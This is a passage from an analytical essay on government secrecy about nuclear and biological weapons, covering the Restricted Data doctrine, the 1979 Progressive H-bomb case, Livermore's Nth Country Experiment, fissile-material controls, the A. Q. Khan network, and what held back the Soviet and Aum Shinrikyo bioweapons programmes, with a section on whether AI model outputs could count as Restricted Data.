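In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to work out what else the army could release. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, doubted that concealing science could help national security for long, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a government history. It sorted the wartime research into subjects to release at once, subjects whose release would serve the country in the long run, and subjects to withhold. By the end of 1946 reviewers had cleared about 500 documents.

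### Restricted Data

In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress could not find a workable line between the two. Members also worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, controlled nearly all information about atomic energy. In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the rules, Quist writes that Congress has never imposed such strict controls on any other subject. He quotes two commentators who compared the response to a tribe walling up its war god for fear that somebody will steal or copy it.

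The act created a category called *Restricted Data*. In the 1954 version, it covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it.

An official must decide that information is secret before it becomes one of most kinds of government secret. Under the *born secret* doctrine, however, anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the start. The rationale is that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much that control cannot wait for an official to hear of it.

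The information also does not have to come from the government. Private people may work out Restricted Data, but they may not pass it to unauthorised people if they have reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Quist points out the odd result that a person without a security clearance could write down Restricted Data and then have no right to keep the paper.

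For decades officials mostly got their way by asking. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the late 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium at the commission's request. The government also classified the results of an exercise at its Livermore laboratory in which young physicists tried to design a bomb from public sources. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that it classified another design, which a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, drew up from public information in 1976 to show that the government should guard plutonium better.

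Congress had loosened the law in 1954, because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share the technology with friendly nations. The old law had treated help with a reactor as help with a bomb. The new law allowed help with reactors, so preventing proliferation came to depend less on secrecy and more on safeguards that monitored nuclear material to stop countries from diverting it to weapons.

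The rule now in force, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), also softens the doctrine. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify privately produced information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision. The first such decision under an earlier version of the rule came in June 2001 and concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. Before classifying anything new, officials must consider whether it is already widely known, whether it would help hostile states or terrorists, and whether the public would benefit from publication. If they have significant doubt, they must not classify it.

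Those questions nearly match three of the four conditions for justified control. They don't directly cover the fourth, that lack of the information is what stops the adversary, though officials must consider whether the information would help an adversary "significantly".

### Morland's article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with little training in physics. He set out to write an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Wilson's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (2021) recounts that Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the weapon. Morland thought citizens needed such information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. His editor, Erwin Knoll, hoped to show that the secrecy did not work.

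On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear, but the magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued. The next day Robert Warren, a federal judge, issued a temporary restraining order. This was a *prior restraint*, an order that stops publication before it happens, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional.

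The government conceded that some of Morland's information was already public. It argued that public facts can still become secret when somebody has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, if the result threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also said the article had a core of information that nobody had published. Bethe supported this in an affidavit for the government, though one of the defence's experts had used one of Bethe's own articles as a public source.

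The magazine's lawyers replied that any diligent person could find the same information and that other countries already had it or could get it. They accepted that freedom of the press has limits, but argued that the country was not at war and that the government's claims of harm were conjecture.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that the article contained important concepts that were not public. He also accepted much of the argument about assembled facts. A writer needs skill to recognise which facts matter and ask the right questions, so a finished article can give readers something that the scattered sources do not. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, a calculation few of the magazine's readers could have made.

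This claim has some merit, since a compilation that saves a weapons programme work is a data hazard. But the claim has no obvious limit, because every good textbook also assembles scattered facts. Morland's success also counts against it, because if a writer who knew little physics could put the article together from interviews and encyclopedias, the scientists of a national weapons programme probably could have too.

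### The harm standard

Warren relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had said that a government at war might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have allowed a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Warren thought *The Progressive* had a weaker case than those newspapers because the Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why they were dangerous, and no specific law covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article.

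He did not think the article would let a small group make a weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large, advanced industry and a team of imaginative scientists. He worried instead that a medium-sized country might build one sooner by avoiding dead ends. He cited as evidence French physicists of the late 1930s, who had left an elementary point out of an equation about chain reactions, an error nobody noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American test.

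Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage a free press, but later courts or legislatures could repair the damage, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could undo. He called this difference the disparity of risk. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

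Warren's reasoning has two weak points. First, he compared the worst outcomes without estimating how likely they were. A very bad outcome can justify action even when its probability is low, but if probability didn't matter at all, a judge could use the same argument to suppress the encyclopedia articles that Morland had read. Second, the harm was not obviously "immediate", because a foreign government would have had to read the article, learn something its own scientists did not know, spend years building the weapon and then use or threaten to use it.

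His evidence that only five countries had hydrogen bombs was also weaker than it looks, because the others may have lacked the industry, the materials or the wish to build one. By his own account, a country needed industry and scientists to use the article, and a country with both was the most likely to work out the concepts without it. The article could save such a country some time, which is a harm, but a much smaller one than annihilation.

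Warren seems to have been uneasy about the case. He wrote that wise and patriotic people held opposite opinions on it, and he worried that bad cases make bad law. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle and warned that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer discuss the disputed passages. The two sides did not agree to this. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which was, to his knowledge, the first time an American court had stopped a publication in this way.

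### The two letters

The injunction lasted only a few months. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes what followed. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he answered in a classified opinion that the government would not let the defendants read. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that, they said, already revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper printed that letter, and several others threatened to print it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) identifies the newspaper as the *Press Connection*.

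At that point the government gave up, and the appeals court cancelled the injunction. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its cover story in November 1979. Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, explains the government's decision slightly differently, saying that other magazines began to run articles about the hydrogen bomb and the government did not want to sue them all. The two explanations are compatible, since an order against one magazine is useless once others are printing the same material.

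Because the government dropped the case, no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. His opinion does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether information can be born secret or whether a private writer can create a secret by assembling public facts. Prosecutors have seldom tested the law in other cases, because a trial over leaked nuclear information can expose more of it. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish, who had passed nuclear weapons data to an Israeli agent, with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

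### What the government gained and lost

By suing, the government showed the world that Morland's article was worth reading. In February he was an amateur who could not be sure he was right, and the magazine had asked the government to check. By the end of March a famous physicist had sworn that the manuscript described the essential design of the weapon. Warren had also found that public sources suggested several designs, none of which correctly described the American type, so anyone who read his findings could infer that Morland's description was more accurate. The department made a similar mistake with the Argonne letter, because classifying its list of published sources revealed that someone thought the list was good.

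Its current rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or discussing the accuracy of anything in print that may be classified, because their comments could do more damage than the original publication. A leak does not automatically declassify the information.

The government's attempt to suppress the article also led to more disclosure. Hansen wrote his letter, and newspapers printed the two letters, in response to the lawsuit. Without the lawsuit, a small magazine would have published one article of uncertain accuracy. It is harder to say whether any foreign weapons programme gained from the publicity. Christianson notes that neither Morland's article nor the others had the many technical details needed to design a weapon, let alone build one.

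The government's best argument was that delay matters. Warren conceded that other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but said timing can decide a great deal, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which arrived too late to have much effect on the war. This is a good argument for lasting secrecy. If hiding a concept delays a hostile state's weapon by five years, its government may change in the meantime, or diplomats may reach an agreement. But Morland had hoped to publish in the May issue and published in November, so the order delayed him by only about six months, and it delayed the information in Hansen's letter by less. To get that delay, the government confirmed the article and gave it national publicity. Officials would probably have protected the secret better by quietly declining to comment in February.

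The failure did little to change the system. Alex Wellerstein writes in *Restricted Data*, his 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy, that by the mid-1960s secrecy had become "so embedded in the fabric of American bureaucracy" that it was hard to imagine anything different. According to a review on the Federation of American Scientists website, he devotes a chapter to Morland, Hansen and another critic, Bill Arkin, and seems to think such open defiance mattered more than conventional attempts at reform.

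The main attempt at reform came in the 1990s, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a great deal of nuclear information. Wellerstein thinks this had little lasting effect. The reviewer in Secrecy News (2021), who saw the effort up close, thinks he gives it too little credit but agrees that O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors than like her. Congress still protects the category of Restricted Data. In December 2025, it added a section to the U.S. Code, *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), that requires officials to check the department's national security documents for such data before releasing them.

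### Text from an AI model

An AI model can quickly collect and combine scattered public facts, a task that took Morland months. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, therefore argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if all its sources are public. They add that *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, might themselves be born secret if people can extract nuclear secrets from those parameters. If a company keeps a model on its own servers behind filters, perhaps only the model's answers would be born secret. A company that had publicly warned about nuclear risks might also struggle to claim that it had no reason to expect harm.

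Zhang and Henderson seem too confident in seeing a high chance that a court would find such a model liable. Their main precedent is *The Progressive*, a preliminary ruling that they admit is not binding and that was never upheld on appeal. The law is also aimed at people who communicate secrets, and a court would have to decide who communicated the secret when a program answers a user's question.

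Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people create by using a model as a tool, but not the model as a speaker in its own right. They think it probably does not protect a model's parameters either. If they are right, a government that wanted to suppress nuclear text from a model might have to meet the same harm standard as in 1979, but it could more easily restrict the release of the model itself. They also doubt that existing precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even of human extinction.

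Officials have said little to settle whether a private company's AI model can create Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy for its own staff, warns that AI tools may produce "controlled information" and tells staff to handle it under the existing procedures for spills of sensitive data, but it does not address private companies' models. ISOO (2026), the federal office that oversees classified information, told agencies in March 2026 not to enter such information into AI systems connected to the internet. Its notice does not address the status of what those systems produce.

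The question is therefore untested. The 2018 rule would fit AI badly in any case, since the Secretary of Energy or the deputy must personally decide whether private information is Restricted Data, and a model can produce text far faster than two people can read it. Companies also cannot tell whether a model's answer reveals a real secret unless someone with access to the secrets checks it. That gave Anthropic a reason to build its filter for nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a collaboration reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process open to smaller developers too, but they also wonder whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments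 may do better to intervene later, after someone has the knowledge.

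## The Nth Country Experiment and the fissile material a bomb needs

Fifteen years before the *Progressive* case, the US government tested whether public information was enough to design an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1964 its weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists who knew no nuclear secrets to design one. Three years later they reported that they had succeeded.

Officials asked because France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry that an unknown number of countries would follow. They called this the "Nth country problem", and the exercise became known as the Nth Country Experiment. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that gets government records declassified, has published three documents about the experiment,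 including a newly released report on the briefings that followed. Government reviewers blacked out most of the technical content.

### Three physicists and a library

The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists, with no weapons experience and only unclassified sources, could produce a credible bomb design. The bomb had to be powerful enough that having a few would give a small nation real influence abroad. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. The organisers had planned on one year, but the project took three years of part-time work, or about three person-years.

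Livermore was full of people who knew how to design a nuclear weapon, so the organisers had to keep the participants from picking up hints. The participants were told to avoid all classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that the writing rule was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The participants also recorded what they had known about nuclear weapons beforehand and any possible security leaks they came across. They held security clearances from the start, because their own ideas would be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they had them.

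The laboratory gave them unclassified technical support and ran calculations for them on its computers. They noted that, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew a bomb could be built and could read twenty years of published research in related fields. Dobson later said that this literature greatly reduced the number of preliminary experiments a designer would need, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

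Dobson and Selden completed a draft report in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" of the design the following April. They considered the design credible without a real test. They had picked the harder of the two basic kinds of atomic bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than interesting problems. If so, three person-years may overstate the time a country would need for a first design.

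### Would it have worked?

Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, writes that the experiment showed that three postdocs "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working atom bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objects that the published parts of the report show only that the postdocs believed in their design. Eby and Germain checked the design with computer programs that the participants did not have, and got different answers for two important numbers. They also found that the result was extremely sensitive to something the participants knew little about, and concluded that "confidence in the expected yield [the size of the explosion] is unwarranted".

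The main evidence on the other side is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank took the two men aside after a final briefing at Livermore and told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein calls the comparison with Hiroshima fairly empty. The Hiroshima explosion was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT, so one of a few thousand tons might also fit the description. Wellerstein's hunch, as he calls it, is that the design would have produced no more than that, if it worked at all, because three new physics PhDs lacked the necessary range of skills.

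The other two documents count somewhat in Frank's favour. Wellerstein observed that in the summary report only the postdocs suggest that the design would work as expected. But Frank opened the later briefings by telling officials that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice for a briefing in December 1967 described the design as "workable". Neither statement is independent evidence, since Frank had helped to run the experiment and the State Department official had learned about it from a briefing. Still, Frank was a veteran designer, and his audiences included the weapons laboratories. The reviewers' doubts, as far as anyone can read them, concern the size of the explosion. The design would probably have exploded with some force, but no public document shows that the force would have met the experiment's standard.

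Frank also told his audiences that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the participants had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Leaving these facts unclassified was an odd choice, because the news that public sources are enough to design a bomb is an idea hazard that could encourage a government that was considering it. The reviewers who prepared the documents for release were more careful with data hazards. They removed the whole bibliography, although everything in it was public, because a list of useful publications would save an imitator much of the searching.

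When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory hired selectively and chose its postdocs even more selectively. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The result therefore applies less to terrorist groups, which cannot pick from the graduates of the best universities, than to governments, many of which could find three physicists that good and add engineers and chemists.

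The experiment bears mainly on the second condition in the case for secrecy, that the information is not already available. By 1967 enough of it was available for able people to get far with a design, but they had no way to check their work. Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a bomb since 1945 has been gaining confidence that it will perform as expected. The United States and the Soviet Union gained that confidence from a great many test explosions. Secrecy did protect Livermore's computer programs, which incorporated some of the experience gained from testing. But the experiment could not measure how much skill it takes to build a bomb or how hard it is to get the fissile material, because the participants did not have to do either.

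### Where the money went

In an appendix to the final report, C. R. Henry estimated what a country would need to make five to ten weapons a year. The major expense would be producing the plutonium. A typical plant would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Running the plant would therefore take several hundred person-years of work every year, compared with three person-years in total for the design.

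The Manhattan Project had spent its money in much the same way. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are *fissile materials*, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending through the end of 1945.

| Site or purpose | Cost, millions of dollars at the time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
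| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research, heavy water and overhead | 134 | 7% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together received 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. Excluding Oak Ridge's research laboratory, headquarters and central utilities, their share is still 74 percent. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein also thinks Germany failed more because it never reached the stage of an industrial programme than because of any error in its physics.

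Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a cheap step can still defeat people who lack the skill for it. The Americans were also in a hurry and built three kinds of enrichment plant at once, so they spent more on materials than a country with more time would. Henry's $60 million is less than a sixth of what Hanford cost, even before adjusting for twenty years of inflation. But material was still the largest expense in Henry's estimate, which was for a small country with no wartime deadline.

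### Counting material instead of guarding ideas

These figures are the best argument for controlling materials. Inspectors can weigh fissile material, seal it and notice when some is missing, whereas a person can copy a design without taking the original, and nobody can be certain of getting the copy back. Making fissile material also takes a large plant, a lot of uranium, hundreds of workers and specialised equipment, much of which a country may have to import. Each of these gives other governments a chance to notice the effort.

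Nuclear *safeguards* make use of this. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear activities. A country must declare its nuclear material, report imports and processing, and supply design information for its plants. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, and can analyse samples from equipment and buildings for traces of undeclared work. Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Safeguards let a country run reactors and train physicists, whereas a serious attempt to contain the knowledge would have to prevent both.

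The main weakness of safeguards is that inspectors start from what a country declares. Libya's safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya then imported nuclear material and carried out nuclear work without reporting it until the end of 2003, when it announced the programme itself. Intelligence agencies had found out earlier by infiltrating Libya's supplier.

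### Knowledge that can be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, dispute the assumption above that design is the easy part. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that designing a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which would disappear if designers stopped working and trained no successors. Nuclear weapons would then have been, in a qualified sense, uninvented, and a country that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original invention.

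Their evidence is mostly historical, and they summarised it for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). The Manhattan Project's physicists expected design to be simple once they had the fissile material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had the help of scientists who had been at Los Alamos, and its attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original project.

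MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who insisted that even the most advanced computer programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed badly.

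This evidence is less decisive than it looks. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so nobody can say how much of the four years was spent learning to make a bomb and how much was spent waiting for plutonium. Livermore's designers failed while trying new materials and techniques, so their failures are better evidence about invention than about copying. A country that received both a design and the material would be a better test, and Dennis thinks Pakistan may have been one. According to news reports that he treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. The gift appears to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to make one.

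Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. In the 1930s, physicists trying to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed unless they recruited someone who had worked with its inventor. Companies now sell accelerators ready-made, with much of the old skill built into the equipment. Dennis concludes that missing know-how makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but rarely stops it.

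MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that nothing in their research rules out a crude device, put together reasonably quickly by people willing to take short cuts. They think South Africa's programme did this to some extent. Their argument is therefore strongest for advanced, reliable weapons, and for a world that has already disarmed. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, develops the point about disarmament, counting the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make it hard to reverse. The argument is a weak objection to controlling materials, because it adds skill as a second obstacle, and producing fissile material takes a great deal of skill too.

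### The Khan network

The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's career is a harder test, because he sold knowledge of how to make the material. In the 1970s Khan stole plans for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the European company Urenco. Pakistan used the plans at its Kahuta plant, which was outside international safeguards. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan later claimed that Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982. He then turned the network of companies that had supplied Pakistan into an export business.

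Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples from Khan's network in the late 1980s, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya placed by far the largest order, for an enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) estimates that the plant needed about a million parts, many of them from a Malaysian factory the network had taken over. The network also supplied a weapon design. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities stopped the ship *BBC China* at Taranto, in southern Italy, and removed five containers with thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its programme.

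The IAEA reported in 2004 that the network had been "of decisive importance" to Libya's programme, which suggests that information can be the bottleneck. Enrichment knowledge helps a state produce fissile material, so controls on information and controls on materials overlap here. Secrecy about how to make fissile material may therefore be worth more than secrecy about how a bomb works.

But Libya got little for its money. When Khan first offered centrifuge technology in 1984, a senior official thought it too demanding for the country, and Libya declined. Libya bought information from him between 1989 and 1991, and later decided it had overpaid. It received its first assembled centrifuges in 1997 and ran one successfully in October 2000, nine years after buying the information. By April 2002 it still had not finished a working group of them. The parts for the large plant arrived without the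 pieces that rotate. Libya never produced any enriched uranium, and told the IAEA that it had done no work on the weapon design. The agency concluded that Libya could not have made the weapon's components anyway.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, goes further, arguing that Khan's network slowed nuclear proliferation. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned, and neither he nor his customers had the designers' know-how. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two on average. The shared parts also exposed customers, since intelligence agencies that recognised a component in one country could look for it in others.

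The comparison of six years with two is weak evidence. Countries that buy help are often the ones least able to manage without it, as Montgomery acknowledges, so Pakistan might have been slow with any design. His argument also fits Libya better than the other two customers. By 2023 Iran had developed at least ten models of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium to various levels. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and soon learned to make the parts at home. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not speed up that test, but centrifuges have probably enlarged its arsenal since. The three customers bought related technology and got very different results, which suggests that a government's ability to organise the work mattered most.

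The engineer Scott Kemp reaches a similar view from a larger set of cases, and finds it much less reassuring. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he presents evidence that even developing countries may already have the technical ability to enrich uranium. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty is running a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of them never built a bomb. Kemp attributes this mainly to politics, since a country with good allies and no serious enemy has little to gain from nuclear weapons and much to lose.

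### States and small groups

Secrecy about bomb design, then, does little to delay a determined state. Such a state can find able physicists and try again if it fails at first. Controls on material and equipment make the project slower, more expensive and easier to detect. If Kemp is right, these controls can't stop most governments indefinitely, but they can give other countries several years to threaten, bargain or reassure. Libya's government used such a period to make a deal.

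Unlike a state, a small group cannot build an enrichment plant or hide several hundred employees, so it would have to steal or buy fissile material. The most useful protections against it are therefore locks, guards and accurate accounts at the places that hold the material. In a 2006 thought experiment described by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated that a terrorist bomb would cost about $5.4 million. That is far below Henry's estimate for a state, but it includes the price of uranium, so it assumes that somebody would sell the group the material. Actual groups have spent much less. The political scientist John Mueller reports that al-Qaeda allotted $2,000 to $4,000 to research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons.

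Design secrecy still has some value against such a group, particularly if the other protections fail. Once a group had stolen enough material, its main remaining obstacle would be its lack of knowledge and skill, and it would be working in a hurry while the police searched for it. It could also settle for a worse weapon than a state could, because a bomb too weak or unreliable for an army could still kill a great many people. Eby and Germain's doubts about the yield of the Livermore design therefore offer little reassurance. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought a terrorist group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

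Keeping designs secret has become harder since the 1960s. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to copy and pass on. Nobody can be sure how many copies there are. But designs that have leaked to some people can still be kept from others. The National Security Archive, which is appealing against some of the cuts in the Livermore papers, finds it hard to dispute that weapon designs deserve special protection.

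## What held back biological weapons programmes: the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both had money and wanted biological weapons, but the Soviet Union got far less than it paid for and the cult never made one that worked. Their programmes suggest that biological weapons are harder and more expensive to make than many analysts have concluded. The analysts drew that conclusion because disease agents occur in nature and the equipment for growing them has ordinary uses in medicine and industry, whereas a country that wants a nuclear bomb has to make or acquire fissile material, which is expensive and hard to hide.

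### What five programmes achieved

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, compares five of them in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014).

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Weapons from several well-known disease agents |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
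| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

The Soviet Union spent about fifty times as much on biological weapons as the United States, though this comparison is rough because the sums come from different periods. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people in hundreds of facilities, and it continued in secret after the country signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It produced weapons, but its work on engineered pathogens, the main interest of its last two decades, never got past an exploratory phase.

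The history of one anthrax weapon helps explain the slow progress. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it, and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce it. The plant received extensive written instructions and samples of the agent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Even then, they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the plant. The plant took five years to achieve production, and its weapon differed from the original. The designers of the Soviet smallpox weapon also had to be on site before another facility could make it.

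Stepnogorsk is clearer evidence about know-how than the Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb, which also had to wait for plutonium. The plant had the design and the material from the start, so it mainly lacked skill. It eventually succeeded, however. If a state can send its experts to the factory and pay for years of failed attempts, a lack of tacit knowledge may delay its programme without stopping it.

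Aum Shinrikyo had no such experts to call on. In March 1995, members of the cult released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons based on anthrax and botulinum, but had failed at every stage.

Ignorance may have held back Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme. Seiichi Endo, who led the work, had trained in virology but was working with bacteria, and he may have misunderstood something basic about one of them. Disruption may also have played a part. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists Aum, Iraq and the Soviet Union among the programmes whose history suggests that the prospect of an inspection or a police visit can be enough to make people stop work, move their equipment and destroy documents or stocks. The two explanations have different implications for secrecy, because a textbook or a patient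 teacher could have supplied a fact Endo lacked, but more reading would have done little to help if interruptions kept his team from learning by practice.

The sarin attack also makes it hard to blame the cult's organisation alone for the failure of its biological programme. The same leaders, under the same need for concealment, obtained a chemical weapon that killed people. Biological weapons may have been harder to make, or the cult may have had better chemists than biologists, but we can't tell which from one group's history.

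### Expertise and organisation as the barrier

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the greatest barrier to biological weapons is expertise, together with the organisation that lets people develop and use it. Materials, equipment and scientific papers matter less because a programme can usually get them. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she blames the opposite view on a habit carried over from thinking about nuclear weapons. Analysts ask whether an attacker can get the technology, see that anyone can buy it, and conclude that the weapon must be easy to make.

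She argues first that plutonium behaves predictably, whereas living organisms change and respond to how people handle them, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. The procedure also leaves out tacit knowledge, some of it so habitual that the person who has it doesn't know it matters.

Other knowledge belongs to a team. People from different disciplines who work together learn to solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and much of that ability disappears when the team breaks up. A programme can therefore lose the ability to make its weapon even if it keeps every document and sample.

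Turning a biological agent into a weapon also takes several further stages. Each needs different specialists, and a failure at one can ruin the work of the others. As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, a long chain of steps hinders weak actors most.

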